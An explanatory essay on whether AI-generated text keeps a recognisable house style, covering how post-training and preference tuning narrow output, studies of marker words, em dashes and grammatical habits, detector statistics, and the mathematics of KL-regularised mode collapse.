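# Will generated media keep a recognisable style or become indistinguishable from human work?

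## What would count as a house style, and what as indistinguishable?

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, music or video in response to a prompt, which is usually a request in ordinary language. The public has used them widely since 2022, and *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing firm Graphite, estimates that half of all articles newly published online are generated. Many readers say they can spot generated text, while others take it for human work. It can be recognisable to the first group and indistinguishable to the second, since they may be looking at different material and have had different amounts of practice. It is therefore hard to discuss whether generated work will keep a recognisable style without first defining "style" and "indistinguishable", and those definitions depend on how a model produces its output.

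### From a prompt to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over all possible answers, some far more likely than others, and each answer is one draw from it. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Image and music generators work differently, but a prompt still fixes a distribution from which each result is drawn. A generator's style is a property of this distribution, of which readers see only samples.

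Developers begin by training a base model to predict the next token in web pages, books and code, often using 5 to 50 trillion tokens. A base model does little more than continue text. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. Because the training text includes so many kinds of writing, a base model can reproduce many of them. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human texts on six dimensions of style and found that a base model matched the human texts best overall.

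Everything after this stage is post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. A post-trained model responds to Lambert's unfinished sentence with two tidy sentences about Bush and his terms in office. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their format, so it matters who wrote them, and often another model did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every training stage. One branch learned from about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, a practice called distillation.

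In the next step, preference tuning, raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train the model to produce more of what raters pick. In the classic method, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a separate reward model is trained to predict the raters' choices, and a KL penalty limits how far the main model drifts from its starting point. A newer method, DPO (direct preference optimization), doesn't need the separate reward model. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert prints one model's answers to the same question before and after preference tuning. Before it, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. Afterwards it gave much the same information, but opened with prose and then switched to a numbered list with bold headings, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert attributes the change to training on the average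 preference of many raters, because the average rater likes a longer, fuller-looking answer. Midjourney shows its users several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, image companies like this use the choices to tune their models.

### House style, and three things that get confused with it

A house style is a set of habits common enough in a model's default output, and rare enough elsewhere, to identify the source. Correct spelling is common in generated text but doesn't identify the source, because plenty of people spell correctly too. The definition specifies default output because a user can ask for a limerick or a legal brief and get something quite different.

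OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a small habit of this kind. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which inadvertently gave high scores to metaphors with creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to responses where users had not selected the personality. A single "goblin" is unremarkable, and the company became concerned only as the uses accumulated.

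Readers also have to connect the habit with its source. *Sounds Like a Machine*, on the blog Linguist in the Wild (2026), uses Asif Agha's term "enregisterment" for the process by which a set of features becomes recognisable as a kind of speech or writing. The phrase "not X, but Y" is centuries old, but it began to sound like a chatbot only after readers had seen it in chatbots' writing often enough. A program can therefore detect a habit statistically well before any reader recognises it.

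Arguments about machine style tend to run together three quantities that researchers measure separately.

**Variety within one model** is how much its answers to the same prompt differ. One measure is the effective number of distinct answers, exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of the total made up by answer *i*. Three equally common answers give 3, while two answers that split 80 to 20 give about 1.65, because the rarer one adds little. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a related measure that uses the similarities between outputs, so nobody has to sort them into types first. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen wholly dissimilar ones score 16. Karouzos and colleagues used this measure and found that sixteen answers from the Olmo 3 base model scored about 3.4, and sixteen from the finished models about 1.8. The finished models' vocabulary was at least as varied as the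 base model's, but their meanings were less varied, so researchers who report that outputs are "less diverse" have to say what they measured.

**Likeness between models** is how close the answers of different models are to each other. Researchers usually measure it by embedding similarity. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, with 1 for the same direction. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to a wide range of models and found average similarities between different models of 0.71 to 0.82. However, a score of 0.7 may show little more than that two texts answer the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that responded to the same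 prompt with plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, against about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

**Distance from human work** is how much a model's habits differ from those of people writing the same kind of thing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises work by Reinhart and colleagues, who found that post-trained models used present participial clauses (such as "marking a new era" at the end of a sentence) two to five times as often as human writers. Two versions of GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" at over a hundred times the human rate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven post-trained models on five kinds of text and found that none matched the human spread of linguistic features, even with up to three human examples in the prompt.

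These quantities can vary independently. Models may all be far from human writing and still differ from each other. Druck found that 65% of the verbal habits in the Graphite study belonged to only one of the three families tested (GPT, Claude and Gemini). *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which human news writers differed more from one another than from any of the models. The models, all base models, wrote like an average writer, whose style is not far from anyone's but is also not very varied.

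A model's writing can be varied and still recognisable. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models to write product reviews in the style of particular Amazon reviewers. On a map of writing style, the reviews from four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, spread about as widely as the human ones. Yet a simple program that counted words and word pairs could tell which of the six models, or a human, had written a review about 87% of the time, where random guessing would be right one time in seven. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, probably does little to hide the model, because temperature leaves a much weaker trace in the text than the model's identity does. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell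 apart one model's outputs at five temperatures, and it was right 37.9% of the time, where chance is 20%. The same method identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time.

The reverse happened when Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but a reader who sees only one of those answers can tell almost nothing about whether a model wrote it, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Even all 750 answers together might prove little, because nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same request, and people may mention a river just as often.

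### Indistinguishable to whom, and from how much?

Generated work is indistinguishable when an observer, given a certain amount of it, cannot tell it from human work more reliably than chance. This definition is incomplete unless it specifies the observer and the amount.

A casual reader reads a text once, for its content, with no particular suspicion. A practised reader has seen a lot of model output and knows some of its patterns. A program can learn from thousands of labelled examples and weigh features that no reader would notice. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, the most informative features included "I've", "it's" and "The". They point out that a text that such a program detects may still fool the person who receives it.

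If a habit appears in 30% of machine-written paragraphs and 10% of human ones, a single paragraph that contains it favours machine authorship by 3 to 1. That is weak evidence, since one human paragraph in ten has the habit too. A paragraph without it slightly favours human authorship, by 90% to 70%, or 9 to 7.

Now take twenty paragraphs by one author, six of which have the habit. If the paragraphs are independent of one another, the ratios multiply:

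3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ ≈ 729 × 0.0297 ≈ 22

The evidence favours a machine author by about 22 to 1, although the same habit in a single paragraph was not enough to identify the author. If only two of the twenty paragraphs had shown the habit, the same calculation would have favoured a human author by about 10 to 1.

This calculation depends heavily on the paragraphs being independent. People have pet phrases, and a human average of 10% can conceal a minority who use the habit constantly. Suppose a fifth of human writers use it in 30% of their paragraphs, just as the machine does, and the rest use it in 5%. The human average is still 10%, but the machine is now only about five times as likely as a randomly chosen human to use the habit in six paragraphs out of twenty. Evidence from several unrelated habits is safer than the same amount of evidence from one.

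The probability that a machine wrote the text also depends on how common generated texts are among those in question. With a ratio of 22 to 1, the probability is about 96% if half of them are generated and about 71% if one in ten is.

The example also illustrates the measures researchers use to judge detectors, programs that label a work as generated or human. Recall is the share of generated works that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of human works that it wrongly labels as generated. Accuracy is the share of all its labels that are right. A detector that sees one paragraph and flags it whenever the habit appears has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, for an accuracy of 60% on an even mix. If it instead sees twenty independent paragraphs and flags the text when five or more contain the habit, recall rises to 76%, false positives fall to 4%, and accuracy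 on an even mix rises to 86%. Raising the threshold to six cuts false positives to about 1%, but recall drops to 58%. Any detector faces this trade-off, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the mix. If one text in a hundred is generated, a program that labels every text human is 99% accurate even though it detects none of the generated ones.

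In real tests, too, more text makes the source easier to identify. Sun and colleagues' program could name the chatbot about half the time from only the first token of an answer, against 20% by chance. Its accuracy rose with longer extracts and levelled off at about 256 tokens. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the closer machine text comes to human text, the more samples even the best possible test needs.

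### The two forecasts

A house style may last because of how people choose between outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that preference tuning often makes a model's default answer much better, while the loss of variety shows only across a whole body of work. A rater who compares two answers has no reason to mark down a habit that looks fine in each of them, so the pressure that creates the style persists even if particular habits change. Druck's counts fit this argument. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 measurable habits, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the habits found in either model appeared in both.

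Generated media may become indistinguishable from human work because developers can remove a habit once they know about it, and complaints from users give them a motive. Astra, for example, uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Base models write more like people than their post-trained versions do, so much of the difference seems to come from choices in post-training, which developers could change. Casual readers also see most generated work one piece at a time, which makes a shared style hardest to notice. However, a fix can take time to reach new models. OpenAI withdrew the reward behind its models' mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to reduce the mentions there.

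## What marks machine-written prose, and do the marks last?

How long a model's prose style lasts depends on which marks make it recognisable. If the only marks are overused words, the style could disappear within a few updates. Researchers have also measured marks that few readers notice or complain about, such as the ratio of nouns to verbs, and these may last longer.

### Words, punctuation and paragraphs

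The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026) compares the newspaper's own articles with versions by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The journalists gave each chatbot a summary of an article and asked it to write the piece without consulting the web. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. Because The Economist has quirks of its own, the journalists also compared the chatbots' texts with journalism from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and with excerpts from novels published between 1950 and 2022.

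The chatbots overused long, abstract words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences". The chatbots, especially Gemini and Claude, also used more rare words ("reindustrialisation") and scientific words ("parameter") than the human writers did. Their most overused word was "and". They used hardly any parentheses, and fewer commas and semicolons than people did. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the study. The chatbots' sentences were long, and they rarely broke up a paragraph with a short one.

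Some of these marks may come from the set-up. The summaries in the prompts were AI-generated, so some of the vocabulary could have come from them. The Economist partly attributes the sparse punctuation to a lack of quotations from experts, which a chatbot with no web access would struggle to supply.

Readers can recognise machine-written text by its formatting before they read it closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, mentions bold type in unusual places, along with the phrases "load-bearing", "genuinely" and "smoking gun". These are one reader's impressions, and Goldsmith-Pinkham used a commercial detector for the actual counting.

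### "It's not X, but Y"

The best-known sentence pattern is to deny one thing, often something nobody had suggested, and assert another, as in "This is not a setback but an opportunity." The Economist counted this pattern together with "not only … but also" and groups of three, and found that ChatGPT and Claude used more of these devices per 1,000 sentences than people or the other two chatbots it tested.

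Each model family has its own variant of the machine style. Druck compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models generated on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply" 12 times as often as the human writers. Claude Opus 5 favoured comparisons such as "less like a … and more like", which it used about 105 times as often as the humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often.

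Ratios like these don't show how often a reader will meet a phrase. If people used a phrase once in a million words, a model that used it 105 times as often would write it only about once in 9,500 words.

Negation also increases when a model has to preserve someone else's meaning. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with models' paraphrases, which contained more negations and adverbial clauses. The human texts had more conjunctions, the reverse of what The Economist found for "and", so a feature that suggests machine writing in one genre may suggest human writing in another.

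### More nouns, fewer verbs

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues measured grammatical habits such as nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun, as when "the company expanded quickly" becomes "the company's rapid expansion". They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic prose and television scripts. They gave a model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's second passage.

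Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as human authors, and present participial clauses, such as "marking a new era", 5.3 times as often. It used the passive voice without a named agent ("mistakes were made") about half as often. They trained a program on 66 such features to sort texts among six models and the human authors. The program was right 66% of the time, against 14% by chance, and most of its errors confused a larger and a smaller version of the same model. It classified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human, and 9.8% of human texts as a model's. Programs trained to separate humans from a single model did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, which suggests that grammatical marks also depend on the genre and the model.

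The noun-heavy style seems to emerge during post-training. In Reinhart and colleagues' test, the base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, and the post-trained versions moved away from those rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) also studied base models, in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, and found fewer nouns and more pronouns than in human news writing, the opposite of the usual pattern in machine-written text.

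*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with texts on the same topics that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in November 2023. Only two of the 50 most common words in the human texts were content words, "people" and "other". ChatGPT's top 50 included 18, the most common being "ethical", in 19th place. ChatGPT's writing also varied less with register, the kind of language that suits a situation. Human essays and encyclopedia entries differed clearly in how often they used words like "not", "that" and "the". When the researchers asked ChatGPT for 1,000 words of each kind, its essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main dimension of this analysis. Rewording the prompt restored some of the contrast, but it was still weaker than in the human texts.

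Dentella and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT avoids tense, mood and other verbal grammar because it has no communicative needs and no way to check a statement against the world. They propose that complex grammar might serve as a litmus test for AI. But base models also lack communicative needs, and their grammar is much closer to human grammar, so post-training explains the difference better.

### "Delve" and the em dash

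The first words to become notorious have already faded. In Reinhart and colleagues' test, GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its 500-word passages, often enough for ordinary readers to notice. By July 2026, The Economist found that chatbots had stopped using "delve" and used "tapestry" less often. Novaknown's *How to Tell AI Writing From Human Writing* (2026) dates the near-disappearance of "delve" to 2025. Druck tracked eleven well-known marks through successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini and found that the marks' average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family.

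As some marker words faded, others replaced them. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Korean shows a similar turnover. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tracked words in 3,000 real abstracts a year and in abstracts that models wrote on request. Each word in a group that includes the verbs for "contribute", "emphasise" and "explore" appeared in 33% to 77% of the abstracts by two models of the 2024 generation, but in 1% to 6% of those by a 2026 OpenAI model. Meanwhile, a new group of words became more common, including a verb for "suggest" that Claude Sonnet 5 used in 41% of its abstracts, compared with 22% of real ones from 2026. Models didn't cause every change, however. The word for "structural" rose from 2% of real abstracts in 2019 to 15% in 2026, but none of the models used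 it in more than 6% of theirs.

The em dash lasted longer, and nobody has established why models use it so much. One explanation for "delve" is that some of the raters in preference tuning spoke African varieties of English, in which the word is more common. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, checked whether this could also explain the dash, but found only 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English, about a tenth of an estimate for English in general. Lamba's *The Optionality Trap* collects the rival theories. Goedecke blames digitised books from the period when dashes were most popular, E. M. Freeburg blames the conventions of Markdown (a simple code for formatting text), and Maria Sukhareva points out that a dash is often the shortest way to join two clauses. Freeburg's counts ranged from zero in some Llama set-ups to over nine per 1,000 words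 in one test of GPT-4.1, so differences in training evidently produce very different rates of use.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive announced that ChatGPT would now obey users who told it in their custom instructions to avoid em dashes. *Has AI Ruined the Em Dash?* (TBPN Digest, 2025) reports the announcement and also describes a student journalist's source who thought a school administrator's email was written by AI because of its dashes. Detection tools gave the email a 0% score for machine authorship, but the source still didn't believe it. OpenAI's change applied only when users asked for it, but Astra's low dash count shows that default dash use has fallen too.

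Other developers' models have changed on a different schedule. Druck found that Claude Opus 5 uses em dashes about as often as human writers, while The Economist found Claude above the human rate. The difference may come from the human texts used for comparison, since dash rates vary widely among them. Goedecke cites an estimate of about 2.5 dashes per 1,000 words for general English. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, counted about one per 1,000 in leading newsletters before ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center's August 2026 analysis of 490,000 web pages found about 0.6 per 1,000 at the start of 2023. A rate of two per 1,000 words would be below the estimate Goedecke cites but more than three times Pew's figure.

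Dashes are still becoming more common on the web as a whole. Pew's figure had almost doubled by the start of 2026, to 1.1 per 1,000 words, and Brewster's newsletters had reached nearly five. These counts mix the output of older and newer models with the work of people, some of whom may have started using more dashes themselves. A reader who judges by dashes alone will now fail to recognise most of Astra's writing and will suspect many human authors.

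A suppressed mark can also return in another form. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, the blogger lalitm searched a record of past coding sessions and found that Claude Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in comments where earlier models had written em dashes. In one session, the punctuation changed when lalitm switched from Claude Fable to Opus 5 halfway through and changed nothing else. One programmer's records aren't enough to establish how general this is, but a filter that searches only for em dashes would miss double hyphens used to interrupt sentences in the same way.

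### Newer marks: caution and density

Some of the marks that appeared in 2026 are harder to search for because they depend on what a sentence does. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied one of these, defensive writing, which they define as narrowing or questioning a claim without support in the material the writer was given. A typical sentence begins "these gains do not by themselves establish that". They asked eight GPT versions and four other models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT, so that the text would hold up under peer review.

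In paragraphs that analysed results, the human authors wrote 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, and GPT-4o's revisions had the same rate. The rate was 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's, or about one every 77 words. Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims outright, which other models almost never did.

How often the models add such qualifications depends on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added any. They added some when asked for scientific accuracy and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Part of this caution is useful. Two PhD students checked a sample against the full papers, and where their judgments of the retractions agreed, they found most warranted. Of 60 added qualifications, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Four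 other students found Astra's cautious versions harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors seemed less certain, although four readers are too few to generalise from.

AI reviewers, by contrast, gave the cautious versions higher scores, and the scores fell when the researchers deleted only the qualifications. The deletions also shortened the text, which may explain part of the fall. If developers or authors use such reviewers to choose between drafts, they may reinforce a habit that human readers dislike. Liao and colleagues could observe only the models' behaviour, so they don't know whether OpenAI's training reinforced the habit in this way.

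Another recent complaint is that machine-written prose is too dense. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. Models stack up nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), turn nouns into verbs ("calendar it") and leave out optional words such as "that". They also pair lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation that "is eating its own tail". All nine of the leading or near-leading models in the study used both this last construction and rare word combinations more often than people did.

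To separate style from content, Clark and colleagues had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning and replaces unusual wording with common wording. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer after translation, so the models could have said the same things more simply. Translation simplifies any prose to some extent, but text from the older Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little, so the method alone can't explain the result. Within the Olmo family, the effect on rare word combinations was larger for the instruction-tuned version than for the base model, and larger still for the version trained for reasoning.

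Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code without checking whether the working is pleasant to read. They tested part of this idea by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, rewarding correct sentences and penalising long ones. Without a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, any length penalty made it choose the shorter wording almost every time, whereas people choose according to context. It also began to drop "that" in phrases it had not met in training, though the habit spread to only one of four unrelated constructions. Because the training of the leading models isn't public, the experiment shows only that pressure for brevity can create a style, not that it did so in those models.

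The density of these marks can also fall. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the statistical margins did not overlap. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) includes user reports that agree with this. One user found Opus 5.5 less AI-like after a day's use, and another described GPT-6 Astra's prose as denser and more tiring, but both reports are little more than impressions.

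### Which marks outlast a release?

*Beyond “AI Language”* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compares texts by six models from a 2024 collection with texts that six more recent models wrote from the same prompts. The prompts covered four topics, with 1,000 texts per topic. For the texts about health misinformation, Rudnicka and Juzek counted the 150 most frequent words and looked for the combination of counts that separated the texts most strongly. All six models in the 2024 set fell on one side and five of the six in the 2026 set fell on the other, although the method was not given the dates. The exception, Mistral Nemo, was released in mid-2024, so it fits the pattern.

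Words such as "individuals", "significant" and "promote" marked the older texts, while "because", "is", "not", "but" and "than" marked the newer ones. Rudnicka and Juzek describe this as a move from formal, noun-heavy prose to a more direct and argumentative style. Models also use "not", "but" and "than" to make corrections and comparisons, so the shift fits Druck's counts as well. The evidence covers a single topic and mostly small or inexpensive models, and only some model families appear in both the older and newer sets.

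Some models changed much more than others. The 2024 version of Claude Haiku used about 2,550 contractions, such as "don't", per million words, and Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini both used roughly 1,100 or 1,200. Haiku 4.5 opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A reader who had learned Claude's habits in 2024 would have had to relearn them, but could still have used the scarcity of contractions as a fair guide to GPT's writing.

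Grammar seems to change more slowly than vocabulary. The preference for nouns appeared in ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 and in GPT-4o a year later, and The Economist still found too many nominalisations in July 2026. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found more nominalisations and present participles in generated reports than in either experts' writing or students' reports from before chatbots. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models contained half as many pronouns as people's own essays and 14% more nouns. Even when asked for minimal edits to existing essays, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. These results are consistent with Rudnicka and Juzek's if newer models use fewer abstract nouns than their predecessors but still more than people do. A direct test would make the same grammatical measurements on successive post-trained versions of one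 model. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares two generations, but its older models are base models and its newer ones are post-trained, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of post-training.

The Economist concludes that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update. Druck's larger comparison supports this for Claude, whose overall word distribution moved closer to the human one between Opus 4 and Opus 5. But GPT-6 Astra's distribution was further from the human one than GPT-4.1's, even though Astra used the well-known marks of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do. Those marks are a tiny part of the nearly 13,000 that Druck found across the nine models, so a developer can reduce the marks people complain about and still release a model whose prose is less like a person's than its predecessor's was.

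## Why does preference tuning narrow what a model produces?

Post-training seems to move a model's writing away from human habits. Preference tuning is the easiest step to analyse mathematically because its goal can be written as one short formula. The formula shows how mild preferences among raters can become strong habits in a model, though it doesn't predict which ones.

### What the training aims for

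During preference tuning, the model answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer. Developers want a high average score, but a model trained on the score alone inevitably collapses, as Korbak and Perez (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first gets a slightly higher score, and a model that only maximises its score will never give the second.

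The KL penalty is there to prevent this. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this step, the reference model π_ref. The penalty is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The training objective is then

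average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

and the model that maximises it is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, we can take the logarithm of the second formula and rearrange it to get r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). Training can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. DPO has the same optimum.

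Training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r(y)/β), and Z rescales the results. Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A small β gives the evidence a lot of weight.

For any two answers, Z cancels:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The ratio of A's probability to B's depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards, so small differences have large effects. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and a difference of 1 multiplies it by about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often set β as low as 0.001. At that value, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, since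 doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### How a small majority takes over

The raters' choices set the scale of the reward. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If 60% prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(ln(1.5)/0.1), or about 58. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time.

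Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived the general form of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. When raters prefer A to B with probability *p* and the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the odds of A in the tuned model are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table gives the share of A in the tuned model's answers.

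| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but hardly any user will see an answer with a probability of one in a million.

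Slocum and colleagues apply their result to wording as well as to opinions. If raters slightly favour one of two synonyms, the tuned model may use it nearly all the time. By their formula, though, a 51% preference has this effect only when β is near the bottom of the usual range. They also trained a Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories tended to give the doctor the same name, gender and relationship to the patient. In both printed examples, a Dr Amelia cares for her father.

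Some of this sharpening is useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed about 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the rest are careless, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is an improvement. The formula treats the naming of fictional doctors the same way, but there is no similar reason to give 98% of them the same name.

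The result also depends on how often the reference model already gives each answer. Suppose it gives A 99 times out of 100 and B once, while 80% of raters prefer B. With β = 1, the tuned model gives B about 4% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 99.99% of the time. A β of about 0.23 would reproduce the raters' 80 to 20 split, but another prompt would need another value. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model favours one answer so heavily that the raters' minority view, or even their majority view, disappears. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, one was very often far more probable than the other. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this, because an answer's probability shrinks with every token added to it.

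A single weight can't solve this because the penalty is the sum of two terms, one that rewards answers with high probability under the reference model and one that rewards variety. Slocum and colleagues give each term its own weight. With the variety weight set to 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split, apart from any remaining influence from the reference model. They got the best results with a variety weight between 1 and the standard value, because quality eventually fell as variety rose.

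### A taste for the familiar

Majority amplification depends on raters preferring one answer, but a request for a joke or a story has many answers that are about equally good. If their rewards were equal, the formula would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the rewards differ because raters have a "typicality bias", meaning that they favour text that feels familiar, other things being equal. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to trust what is easy to read.

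Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model assigns to a text, since a base model has learned what is common in a huge collection of writing. They split the reward into the answer's true quality and a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

When this goes into the formula for the optimum, the bonus becomes exp((α/β) ln π_ref(y)), which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref(y) already there, it gives

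π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power. Suppose the reference model gives three such answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 0.4/0.1 = 5. Raising 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fifth power gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 92%, 7% and 1%. The effective number of distinct answers falls from 2.8 to 1.4, even though no rater preferred any of the three.

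To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

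They also ran a cruder check on four preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This is weaker evidence about human taste because the check did not hold quality constant, and GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets.

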